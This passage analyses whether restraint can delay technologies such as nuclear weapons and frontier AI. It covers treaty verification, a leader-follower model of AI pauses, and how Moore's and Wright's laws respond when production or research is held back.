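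In his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe described how competition can limit a society's choice of technology, a mechanism he called military-economic adaptationism. Societies may accept or reject a technology for many reasons, but a society whose choices leave it weak may lose a war, fall behind economically, or copy its stronger rivals to avoid that fate. Over a long enough period, the surviving societies all have the technologies that confer power, and history looks as though it had only one possible course. Dafoe argued that this kind of determinism is more plausible for whole societies over long periods than for individual decisions. Competition can therefore make a technology likely over a century while still leaving a government room to refuse it for decades.

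The computer scientist Bill Joy shared many of Vinge's fears but drew the opposite conclusion in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). Joy believed that people could not shield themselves from the most dangerous future technologies, and that the only realistic alternative was "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting their development. He pointed to arms control for nuclear and biological weapons as a precedent. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas discusses the essay in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022).

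Joy's argument shows at most that relinquishment is necessary, while Vinge denies that it is possible. The history of biological weapons gives each of them some support. The United States gave up its programme in 1969 without waiting for anyone else. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest programme in the world. The treaty had no inspections, and the cheating went on for about two decades. Yet the United States did not restart its own programme, probably in part because it had nuclear weapons and so had lost little by stopping.

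### The nuclear states that never appeared

Nuclear weapons should be a strong case for the inevitability argument, since they can protect a country from invasion and are a mortal threat in an enemy's hands. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country physically able to build them had yet resisted the temptation. He was extrapolating from three or four countries, but most experts agreed. *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* (Robichaud 2023), an essay in the magazine Asterisk, cites a review of forecasts from 1949 to 1964 in which an overwhelming majority of classified and academic studies treated the spread of nuclear weapons as inevitable.

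John F. Kennedy repeated such forecasts of nuclear proliferation as a candidate and as president. During the 1960 campaign he said there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capability by the end of 1964, according to Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). In March 1963 he warned that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have the weapons by the 1970s, as quoted by History News Network. He had recently received a secret Pentagon study that forecast eight new nuclear states by 1973, on top of the existing four, and many more as the cost fell.

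| Forecast | Nuclear states expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy in 1960, for the end of 1964 | 10 to 20 | 5 |
| Pentagon in 1963, for 1973 | 12 | 6 |
| Kennedy in 1963, for the 1970s | 15 to 25 | 7 or 8 |

The last number depends on whether one counts South Africa, which was then building its first bomb. Robichaud counted nine nuclear-armed states in 2023.

A Pentagon study named eight countries that might build nuclear weapons. China and Israel had the bomb by 1973, India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six weapons and dismantled them. Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany never built any. Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that the study also listed reasons countries might abstain, including cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, international repercussions and moral pressure. Like the nuclear-power forecasters of 1975, the Pentagon's analysts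 identified the right constraints but underestimated their effect.

Forecasters had underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would become the first country to follow the United States. Early in 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb by the middle of 1953, and in 1950 at the earliest. It tested one within months. The argument from competition therefore fits America's main rival better than the dozens of countries that might have come next.

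Kennedy's warnings may also have helped prevent the nuclear proliferation he predicted. Council for a Livable World, an arms-control group, traces American leadership in negotiating the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to advice that the government should give the issue "far greater weight and support". A forecast of what will happen if nobody responds can be accurate even when the predicted outcome doesn't occur, because the forecast can lead people to respond.

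### Why most countries did without the bomb

Knox and Squassoni say most observers give the treaty the pivotal role. Countries that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share the technology, and other members agreed not to acquire weapons and to accept IAEA inspections. Robichaud considers the early treaty too weak to explain much by itself. China and France initially refused to join, as did several countries with active weapons programmes, and inspectors could visit only sites that a government chose to declare.

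In his account, India's 1974 test persuaded governments to strengthen the rules. The CIA had expected only one country to cross the nuclear threshold between 1966 and 1976, but within a year of the test it listed ten candidates. Exporters agreed on a list of equipment they would sell only under inspection, and membership of the treaty rose from 46 to 91 countries by 1975. After 1974 only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa acquired nuclear weapons.

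Alliances may also explain why some countries did not build nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies that did without the bomb, and the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own. This explanation fits Japan and West Germany well but cannot account for Sweden, which belonged to neither alliance and had seriously considered a weapon.

The cost of nuclear weapons also discouraged countries from building them, though that cost was partly a result of policy. Pakistan and North Korea showed that even poor countries could build them if they were determined enough. Export controls made the attempt slower and more expensive, and governments that tried risked sanctions or attack. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007.

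Robichaud suspects that norms may have mattered more than any of these. As people learned what the bombs had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many leaders came to think nuclear weapons had little military or political value. Regional treaties strengthened that view. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed one, and each signature reassured the neighbours that they did not need a bomb. But the effect of norms is hard to measure, because a government that never wanted the bomb can sign a treaty against it without giving anything up.

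These explanations overlap too much to tell how much each one contributed. But they all count against the claim that abstaining countries lose. A country with a powerful protector, or with neighbours that have also abstained, may be safer without a bomb than with one. Most governments decided against it after weighing the benefits and drawbacks, so they were not resisting a strong temptation year after year.

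The argument that competition defeats restraint fits the superpowers better. Arms control slowed their build-up, but they still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. Countries that did without the bomb kept the number of nuclear states down but could not stop the two leaders from building more, so non-proliferation is limited evidence for forecasts of a technology's frontier.

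Nuclear inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq and secret plutonium extraction in North Korea and Romania, and Robichaud thinks a careful, patient cheater would probably succeed. The non-proliferation system survived because most members did not want to cheat and the rest faced some risk of discovery. Knowledge of how to make a bomb spread early, but a bomb also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which countries can produce only in specialized plants. Controlling those plants helped keep nuclear weapons rare.

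### Maas's survey of abandoned technologies

Maas looked for other technologies that people delayed or gave up, including many that contemporaries had thought inevitable. He reports that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The physicist Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet.

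Some cases in the survey do not meet the definition of deliberate restraint. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had seen the opportunity earlier. English investors avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas acknowledges that motives are often hard to establish, and he finds real concern about risk, treaties, international standing or public pressure in only "a few cases".

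He argues that people underestimate how common restraint has been because unbuilt technologies are easy to overlook. People remember new weapons and broken treaties more readily than cancelled proposals. Historians who do notice a cancelled proposal may assume that it could never have worked and that its sponsors would otherwise have raced to build it. This is a good reason to distrust an impression that restraint never works. But like AI Impacts' collection, the survey does not show how often restraint succeeds. Measuring that would require a list of technologies that rivals wanted and were able to build, including those they did build.

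One of Dafoe's examples shows how competition can end restraint after a long delay. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns restricted firearms for about 250 years, though historians dispute how complete the restrictions were. Japan was at peace and largely closed to foreigners for most of that time. After American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, it rapidly acquired modern weapons. Dafoe's theory predicts this pattern, but a forecaster in 1650 who expected competition to soon force Japan to rearm would have been about two centuries too early.

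Maas does not expect restraint on AI to be easy. Countries found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to develop, had an uncertain reward and produced nothing useful to sell along the way. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. He judged in 2022 that these conditions were weak or absent in AI, and that AI also lacked many of the features that had made coordinated bans on weapons possible.

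Public opinion now looks less favourable to AI developers than it did then. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organization 80,000 Hours, reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. AI still differs commercially from nuclear-powered aircraft, though, because an aircraft earns nothing until it flies, whereas AI companies can sell each generation of their systems while they develop the next.

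Competition between those companies also discourages restraint. Rodriguez argues that a company that holds back for even a week gives its rivals a chance to win over its customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to slow down first even if all would prefer a slower pace. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Rodriguez expects a pause to set a company back further if AI systems take over AI research. A one-month pause now puts a company about a month behind, but a rival with thousands of automated researchers, which do not yet exist, might do several months' worth of work in that time.

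### How long a leader can stop before a follower catches up

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) quantifies the competition between two countries with a model of a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leading developer to those behind it. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is faster when the gap is wider.

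A simplified example shows why a leader that halts stays ahead for longer than six months. Suppose the leader stops when the follower is six units behind. Until then, both countries advance by one unit a month, with the follower getting 0.8 units from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research.

| Months after the leader stops | Remaining gap | Follower's monthly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
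| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

At its original speed the follower would have caught up in six months. But as it approaches the leader it has less left to copy, and by the end it relies on its own slow research. The general formula for the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u)/δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the follower's initial progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. In the example, δ is 0.133 and u is 4, which gives 12.1 months. In Gan's full model, research accelerates as compute grows and AI systems become more useful to researchers, and the follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion.

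The 12-month catch-up time and the six-month lag are assumptions that Gan took from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then calculated, rather than measured, the 81 per cent diffusion share that would make them consistent. In the simplified version, with the catch-up time kept at 12 months, a four-month lag raises the share to 94 per cent and an eight-month lag lowers it to 58 per cent.

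If the assumptions are roughly right, restraint by the leader alone can delay the technology a great deal. The model covers the period from an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader completes this period in 18 months at full speed. If the leader pauses at the start for 36 months while the follower continues at full speed, the follower overtakes it after about a year. The leader still finishes first, at month 39.6, helped by the compute it accumulated during the pause. The technology arrives 21.6 months later than it would have at full speed, and the same country gets it first, which is the opposite of what the inevitability argument predicts.

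A leader that paces its research can also keep its lead. In the model, the leader normally spends half its compute on research to make its systems more capable. It could cut that share to about 0.86 per cent and still stay ahead indefinitely, because the follower's research is so slow. At 0.85 per cent, the follower catches up just as the leader finishes, at month 46.9.

These results depend heavily on the follower being weak. Its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's full speed when the two are compared at the same capability level and date. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months.

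### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Gan then supposes that both countries agree to stop making their systems more capable while continuing safety research. Each would prefer this to a race, but would do better still by secretly advancing while the other waited. He assigns illustrative values of 2.5 to mutual restraint, 1.0 to a race and 3.2 to a secret advance that succeeds. A country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in the race.

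Monitoring can make cheating unattractive even if it misses most violations. With a 32 per cent chance of getting caught, a cheat's expected payoff is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the agreement. The claim that rivals cannot abstain together without reliable verification is therefore too strong, at least for governments that compare expected payoffs. But such monitoring would give little protection to a country whose rival cheated anyway, because the attempt would still succeed 68 per cent of the time.

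The agreement weakens as compute grows. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. After two years, each country has 16 times as much compute as it had at the start, but the frontier has not moved, so a follower that cheats could reach it in 5.7 months instead of 12. This leaves the leader less time to discover the cheating and respond, so monitors must find evidence more quickly, which costs more. Each country's payoff from mutual restraint is only 1.5 higher than its payoff from a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

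| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, months | Cost of sufficient monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost of enough monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, after which the two countries would rather race than pay it. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible even at the start. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme, the 18.9 months fall to 14.8.

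The AI Futures Project has proposed that China and the United States pause for five years from 2035, much longer than any of these periods. An agreement could last longer if it made cooperation more valuable. Gan calculates that requiring both countries to do the same safety research, and verifying that they did, would extend the agreement in the example from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

Close rivals would find it harder to agree. If two countries are equally capable, one that secretly advances takes the lead immediately, so an agreement can work only if a short lead is of little use. The agreement can last until month 12.4 if a country needs a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, but it cannot begin if a six-month lead is enough.

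These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence, and the results change sharply when he varies the risks. If he uses his scenario's own 80 per cent chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before then, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the other side cheat than join in, so its threat to respond is not credible. With a much lower risk, the countries gain less from cooperating, and at the original monitoring cost the agreement lasts about three days. The model better supports the general claim that growing compute shortens the time available to respond. Even when an agreement is possible, both countries might choose to race.

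### How much Chinese developers depend on American progress

The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese AI models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best systems private for months. A contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk personally estimates that this adds about two months to the gap.

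The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that leading American AI companies would be about 13 months ahead of Chinese developers if the Chinese developers could not learn from American models. The estimate is based on the American companies having about 16 times as much AI compute, and it assumes that past relations between compute and capability hold. The institute estimates that Chinese developers cut this lead by about 6.5 months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk adds that followers also benefit from published ideas, stolen secrets and training data that gets cheaper with time.

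The estimate of distillation's effect is based on little evidence, and the effect may already be shrinking. Anthropic reported early evidence that its defences had cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects them to find ways round those defences. ChinaTalk also notes that much useful information stays visible when a model writes code, because developers can see the actions it takes and test the results.

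These estimates broadly agree with Gan's assumptions about the lag and the catch-up time. If the United States stopped today, and Chinese developers using only their own compute could reach today's frontier 13 months after the Americans did, catching up would take between seven and 13 months. Progress after that is much less certain. In Gan's model, the follower advances very slowly once it has nobody to copy. The compute estimate implies that a developer with less compute can keep the same pace from further behind, as long as its supply of chips and ideas keeps growing. An American halt would then delay the frontier by about a year, whereas in Gan's model the delay could be much longer. Neither calculation tests how a follower would perform without a leader, because Chinese companies have always had American work to learn from.

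The form of restraint affects how much a follower can gain. If American companies kept developing but held each model back for another six months, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that this delay would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it. Limits on American compute or automated research would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. Other developers may depend on the one a law restrains, and Vinge leaves this out when he claims that the law merely hands them the technology.

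### How governments could lose the ability to verify restraint

Gan counts time from the start of a pause. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) considers how restraint could become harder before governments decide to attempt it. The paper describes possible routes to failure but doesn't estimate their likelihood. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued for a halt to advanced AI.

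Barnett's plan for an agreement would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute. Governments would gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor, and would track new chips from the factory. This is feasible now because relatively few data centres contain most of the world's AI computing power and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. He also cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

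Better algorithms could undermine such an agreement because they reduce the compute that training requires. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slower rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years. At the faster rate, it would need about 28 after two years. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips fairly easily, but not a few dozen chips in an ordinary building. A lasting agreement might therefore have to restrict some research as well as training, and research is harder to inspect.

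Verification also becomes much harder once a developer has trained a dangerous system. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, take up about a terabyte for the largest open models and are easy to copy. A government could delete every copy it had and still be unable to prove to a rival that it had done so.

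Barnett lists 15 developments that could remove the option of restraint and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, including continued algorithmic progress and the creation or release of dangerous models. He rates four as reversible, and three of those are political: the influence of AI companies, refusal to accept inspections and weak enforcement. Governments that refuse inspections today could therefore accept them later, when inspections no longer work. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, so his argument supports preparing early but doesn't give forecasters a date after which restraint becomes impossible.

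### Where the inevitability argument is strongest

It is hard to dispute that someone will want a useful technology, but how much this matters depends on what is being forecast. One determined developer can advance the frontier, but a forecast of how many countries will acquire a technology can be too high if most of them are content without it, as happened with nuclear weapons.

Competition is most likely to overcome restraint when rivals are closely matched, a small lead is valuable and each step brings an immediate reward. The superpowers' arms race met these conditions, and competition between leading AI companies nearly does. The conditions apply much less when the leader is far ahead and its followers depend on its work, or when a country can rely on allies for protection.

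Knowledge spreads in almost every field, but rivals may still be able to verify an agreement if the technology needs rare materials or large facilities. Nuclear weapons need both. Restraint in embryo editing, which needs neither, relies mainly on the attitudes of doctors and scientists. Training a frontier AI system currently takes an enormous data centre, but the trained system fits on an ordinary storage drive. The inevitability argument is therefore weaker for a system that nobody has yet trained than for one whose weights have already spread.

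## How restraint changes the shape of a growth curve

Restraint can delay a growth curve, lower its growth rate or put a ceiling on it. It can also cause a dip, after which faster growth brings the technology back to its old trend. The length of a pause can be a poor guide to its effect on a forecast, which also depends on how fast the technology grows once the restraint ends. In Gan's model, the leader paused for 36 months but the technology arrived only 21.6 months late.

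### Four shapes in one example

Suppose an index of a technology's performance doubles every four months. Without restraint, it reaches 10 times its starting level in 13.3 months and 100 times in 26.6. The table shows how long the index would take to reach those levels under different kinds of restraint, all starting at month 0. In the last row, developers stop for 12 months and then progress at twice the normal growth rate until the index is back on its old trend.

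| | Months to reach 10 times | Months to reach 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 13.3 | 26.6 |
| 12-month pause | 25.3 | 38.6 |
| Half the growth rate | 26.6 | 53.2 |
| Ceiling of 5 times | never | never |
| 12-month pause, then recovery | 18.6 | 26.6 |

The simple pause delays both levels by 12 months. Halving the growth rate delays the first level by 13.3 months and the second by 26.6. Unlike the delay from a pause, which is fixed, the delay from a lower growth rate increases the further ahead one forecasts.

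An index with a doubling time of T months reaches M times its starting level after T × log₂M months. A pause of D months adds D to that time, whatever M is. Cutting growth to a fraction f of its former rate divides the time by f, so the delay grows with M. In the example, the index reaches 8 times its starting level at month 24 under either kind of restraint. The pause causes the longer delay for levels below that, and the lower growth rate does for levels above it.

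The same delay looks larger when we compare levels on a fixed date. Twelve months is three doublings, so from month 12 onwards the paused index is always at one-eighth of the level it would otherwise have had, although it reaches each level only a year late. With half the growth rate, the index is also at one-eighth of the old trend at month 24, but by month 48 it is at one sixty-fourth.

The shape of the curve also depends on how long the restraint lasts. If growth runs at half its normal rate for two years and then recovers, it ends up one year behind. A ceiling also causes only a delay if somebody later removes it. The index would hit the ceiling of 5 times at month 9.3, so removing it at month 21.3 would delay growth by 12 months. Repeated pauses lower the average growth rate. Developers who stopped for one month in every three would progress at two-thirds of their former rate for as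 long as the pauses continued. A forecaster who knows only that a government plans a "pause" or a "limit" still has to estimate when it will end and whether another will follow.

### When a dip ends in recovery

In the recovery example, developers have to double the growth rate for a full year to make up for the lost year. The index rejoins the old trend at month 24, at 64 times its starting level. A forecast that ignored the pause would be eight times too high at month 12 but correct at month 30.

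The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil describes this shape in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to one of his books. He writes that after each recession, including the Great Depression, the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been without the recession. This is most plausible when a slump leaves factories and workers' skills intact, because production can then recover quickly. A halt in research is different because nobody makes the discoveries that would have guided the next experiments. Recovery then depends on whether inputs accumulate during the pause (an overhang), as the leader's compute does in Gan's model, and whether a shortage of those inputs was the main limit on progress.

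Statistical forecasting methods also differ in whether they predict that a technology will recover lost progress. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, fit a line to a technology's whole cost history and extend it. The cost of solar power had risen above its trend in the years before 2009, partly because materials had become more expensive, so their forecast drops sharply in the first year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead use a random walk with drift, in which each year's cost starts from the previous year's actual cost, falls by an average percentage and then moves up or down by a random amount. The model has no tendency to return to the old line, so lost progress is recovered only if later random changes happen to lower the cost enough.

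Farmer and Lafond tested their model on 53 technologies by forecasting past costs from earlier data, and found that it described the size of its forecast errors well. This result makes a lasting delay a more cautious assumption than a full recovery. But ordinary fluctuations in cost may be a poor guide to what happens after a deliberate halt, especially if money and equipment pile up during it.

### Progress that depends on time or on production

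All four shapes apply only if restraint affects progress. Whether it does depends on what drives the curve, and two well-known laws differ on what that is.

Nagy and colleagues use a general version of Moore's law, in which the cost of one unit of any technology falls exponentially with time:

c = c₀ × e^(−mt)

Here c₀ is the cost at the start, t the number of years since then and m the rate of decline. The formula contains nothing that a government or company can change. If a government halved production, the forecast would stay the same. Nagy and colleagues therefore say that under this law progress is "inexorable".

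Under Wright's law, the experience curve, cost depends on how much people have made:

c = c₀ × (Z/Z₀)^(−w)

Z is cumulative production, or everything made so far, Z₀ is its value at the start, and w measures how strongly cost responds. The fall in cost as Z grows is usually explained by workers and managers learning by doing. A w of 0.32, which means that cost falls 20 per cent with each doubling of Z, is realistic. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launch, finds that a 1 per cent increase in the cumulative payload sent to space goes with a 0.34 per cent fall in launch cost per kilogram, or about 21 per cent per doubling.

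Suppose that a product's cumulative production has been doubling every two years and that its cost has fallen by 20 per cent with each doubling. If this pace continues for ten more years, production will double five times and cost will fall to 33 per cent of its current level. If restraint slows production so that the cumulative total doubles only every four years, it will double two and a half times and cost will fall to 57 per cent. A forecast that fitted Moore's law to the same past data would give 33 per cent in both cases, because it assumes that cost falls at a constant rate over time.

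Restraint on production can take other forms, and Wright's law gives a different forecast for each.

| What happens to production over the ten years | Remaining cost under Wright's law |
|---|---|
| No restraint | 33% |
| Annual output drops by half, then grows as fast as before | 41% |
| Production stops for four years, then resumes its old growth | 51% |
| Cumulative production doubles every four years | 57% |
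| Annual output stays at its starting level | 62% |
| Production stops for all ten years | 100% |

Halving annual output once has a fairly mild effect. Output stays one doubling behind where it would have been, so in the long run cost reaches each level two years late. Freezing annual output slows progress much more but does not cap it. Makers keep gaining experience, and after twenty years cost has fallen to 51 per cent of its level when the freeze began. But each further doubling of cumulative output takes about twice as long as the last.

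A less familiar law, which Nagy and colleagues credit to Goddard, says that cost depends on annual output because large factories are cheaper to run per unit. Under this law, restraint would undo progress as well as slow it, since a smaller industry would have higher costs. Goddard's law forecast less well than the others over short periods, which suggests that makers keep some of what they gained from past production. But few of the technologies in Nagy and colleagues' database had a large fall in output, so they could hardly test the effect of restraint.

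### Why past data rarely separate the laws

Wright's and Moore's laws make the same forecast as long as production grows exponentially. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the algebra is short. If cumulative production grows at a rate g, then Z = Z₀ × e^(gt), so t equals ln(Z/Z₀)/g. Putting this into Moore's law gives

c = c₀ × (Z/Z₀)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law with w equal to m/g. In the example above, a 20 per cent fall every two years is the same as a fall of 10.6 per cent a year, and nobody could tell from past costs which of the two was the cause.

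Nagy and colleagues checked whether real technologies behave this way. They collected annual costs and production for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, over periods of 10 to 39 years. For each one, they fitted several laws to the data up to a past date and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and each technology's measured w was close to the m/g that Sahal's formula predicts.

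*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports a similar result from a later test. When one law's cost forecast was too high, the other's usually was too, by about the same amount. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate.

These tests provide little evidence about restraint because of the technologies they cover. To enter the database of 62, a technology needed at least ten years of unbroken cost and production figures, so one that a government had banned after five years could not qualify. Restraint would produce cases in which production does not grow exponentially. Nagy and colleagues say they would need enough such cases to tell the laws apart, and that they had almost none.

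Cause and effect can also run the other way. When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, so production rises. An economist who saw only the curves for production and cost might credit the fall in cost to experience, and wrongly conclude that limiting production would have prevented it.

### What wartime production adds

To separate the laws, economists need a case in which production rose and fell for reasons largely unrelated to cost. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, use American military production in the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces ordered what they needed for the fighting, putting speed of delivery ahead of price. Orders later levelled off and dropped. Ford, for example, started making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and was building 400 a month by September.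 Output had fallen sharply by the next spring, but the labour that went into each car kept falling too.

The armoured car counts against Goddard's law, under which lower output should have raised the cost. It fits both of the others, since time was passing and cumulative production was still growing. To measure the two effects, Lafond and colleagues combine the laws in one formula:

c = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

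The formula becomes Wright's law when a is zero and Moore's law when b is zero. Both a and b were estimated from three sets of records.

| Records | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships, vehicles and other products | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices in 7 branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

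They conclude that experience and the passage of time contributed about equally. If the same shares applied to the ten-year example, and production slowed to one doubling every four years, the final cost would be between 41 and 48 per cent of the original. Moore's law predicts 33 per cent and Wright's law 57 per cent, so restraint on production would slow progress, but by less than Wright's law alone implies.

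The estimates are not equally reliable. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears when each branch has its own time trend, but the uncertainty is large enough that the original estimate could still be right. The effect of experience also varied greatly between products. Mishina's earlier study of the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed, and rejected cumulative production as the cause of the earlier gains. Lafond and colleagues found that Mishina's result did not hold for their products in general, but it could hold for some.

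Restraint can also affect the progress attributed to the time trend. The trend stands for every cause other than experience with the particular product, and these causes may include ideas from other industries and government research. Federal research grew very fast during the war, but Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for each product that would let them separate its effect. A ban on aircraft research would have stopped much of this work, whereas it would have continued under a ban on making one kind of aircraft. The study is therefore most useful for judging limits on production and much less useful for judging limits on research.

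Its evidence also comes from a surge of about five years, when governments wanted as many weapons as industry could supply. Nobody knows whether the equal split would apply to a technology that a society held back for decades.

### Kurzweil's claim about wars and depressions

Kurzweil's claim goes beyond Moore's law. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he described a smooth progression in computing over 110 years, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 American census. By his count, the amount of computation a dollar could buy had grown a trillionfold in a century, with no visible effect from the Great Depression, either world war or the Cold War. He told Fortune (2017) that government decisions have "no impact on the basic trends". The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson similarly calls the pace of innovation "exogenous to the economy" on steve.blog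 (2023).

A delay is hard to see on a chart of this scale. A trillionfold increase is about 40 doublings, or one every two and a half years. If all progress in computing had stopped for five years, every later point would be two doublings lower, which is 5 per cent of the chart's height. Differences in performance between machines of the same period could easily hide a gap of that size. Yet a ten-year forecast made just before the halt would have been too high by a factor of four.

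There are also signs that the Second World War did make the curve steeper. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *ROBOT*, estimates that calculation became a thousand times faster between 1900 and 1940, doubling about every four years, and a million times faster between 1940 and 1980, doubling about every two. Moravec writes that the pace quickened when electronic computers appeared during the war. Governments paid for several of the early machines to break codes and calculate the paths of shells, but electronic computers might have come soon anyway, so this does not prove that the war caused the change. The main chart Kurzweil now presents covers 1939 to 2023, according to Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, so it begins too late to show how computing fared in the Depression or the First World War.

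Even if computing had grown perfectly smoothly through the Depression and wartime, that would be weak evidence about restraint. The Depression made most things harder to pay for, but nobody was trying to stop computing, and wartime governments badly wanted more of it. In Chalmers's terms, wars and depressions are situational defeaters, whereas deliberate restraint is a motivational one. A technology can keep advancing despite situational defeaters and still be held back by a motivational one. Italy, for example, closed its nuclear plants in peacetime, when it was richer than it had ever been.

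Kurzweil explains the smooth trend by arguing that computing has moved through a series of technologies, from electromechanical machines to vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, and a new one took over as progress in the old one slowed. If he is right, a rule against one kind of component would achieve little, because developers would switch to another. A limit on what computers may do, or on how much computing anyone may own, would apply whichever component they used.

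*Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter critical of Kurzweil, objects that there is no guarantee a successor technology will arrive in time to continue a trend, and that economic pressure or changes in society might prevent it. Its example is the record for the fastest human travel, which rose exponentially as trains gave way to cars, aircraft and rockets. The growth stopped on 26 May 1969, when the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles an hour on their way back from the Moon, and their record still stood in 2024. The chapter calls the cause arguably political, but it also stresses that going much faster would be so expensive that only large nations could pay for it. As with supersonic airliners, it is hard to tell how much of the halt was due to choice and how much to cost.

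Kurzweil's own equations leave room for human choice. In the 2005 appendix, he writes the growth of knowledge about computing as

dW/dt = c₂ × N × V

where W is knowledge, V is the power of computers, which he takes to be proportional to W, and N is the resources that people devote to computing. The growth rate of knowledge is then proportional to N. If a government halved those resources, knowledge would grow half as fast. If it froze them, growth would continue at a steady rate instead of accelerating, and if it cut them to nothing, progress would stop. Kurzweil gets his ever-steeper curve by assuming that N grows exponentially, which requires people to keep spending more. Chip companies did so partly because they used Moore's law to plan their research, as *The real cost of sequencing* mentions.

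He has also accepted that caution can slow a technology. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he said in 2024 that brain-computer interfaces had fallen behind his schedule because of safety concerns about testing them on people. He expected brain simulations to get round the problem.

Computing itself may also have fallen behind Kurzweil's forecast. In 2005 he predicted that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity*, from the personal newsletter Letters from Prometheus, reports that Kurzweil's own data for that year fell short of the forecast by a factor of about 100. His equation put 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2016, so a gap of that size is a delay of six or seven years. The shortfall suggests that the trend is less fixed than Kurzweil claims, but it is not evidence for restraint, because nobody had been trying to stop computers from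 getting cheaper.

### Restraint that the trend already includes

A growth curve measured under existing rules already reflects their effect. Suppose that safety tests slow the index in the first example, so that it doubles every four months instead of every three. A forecaster who extends the four-month trend has allowed for the tests, perhaps unknowingly. Lowering the growth rate to account for regulation would count the same restraint twice. A change in the rules would alter the forecast. If the government abolished the tests, the index would reach 100 times its starting level in 19.9 months instead of 26.6.

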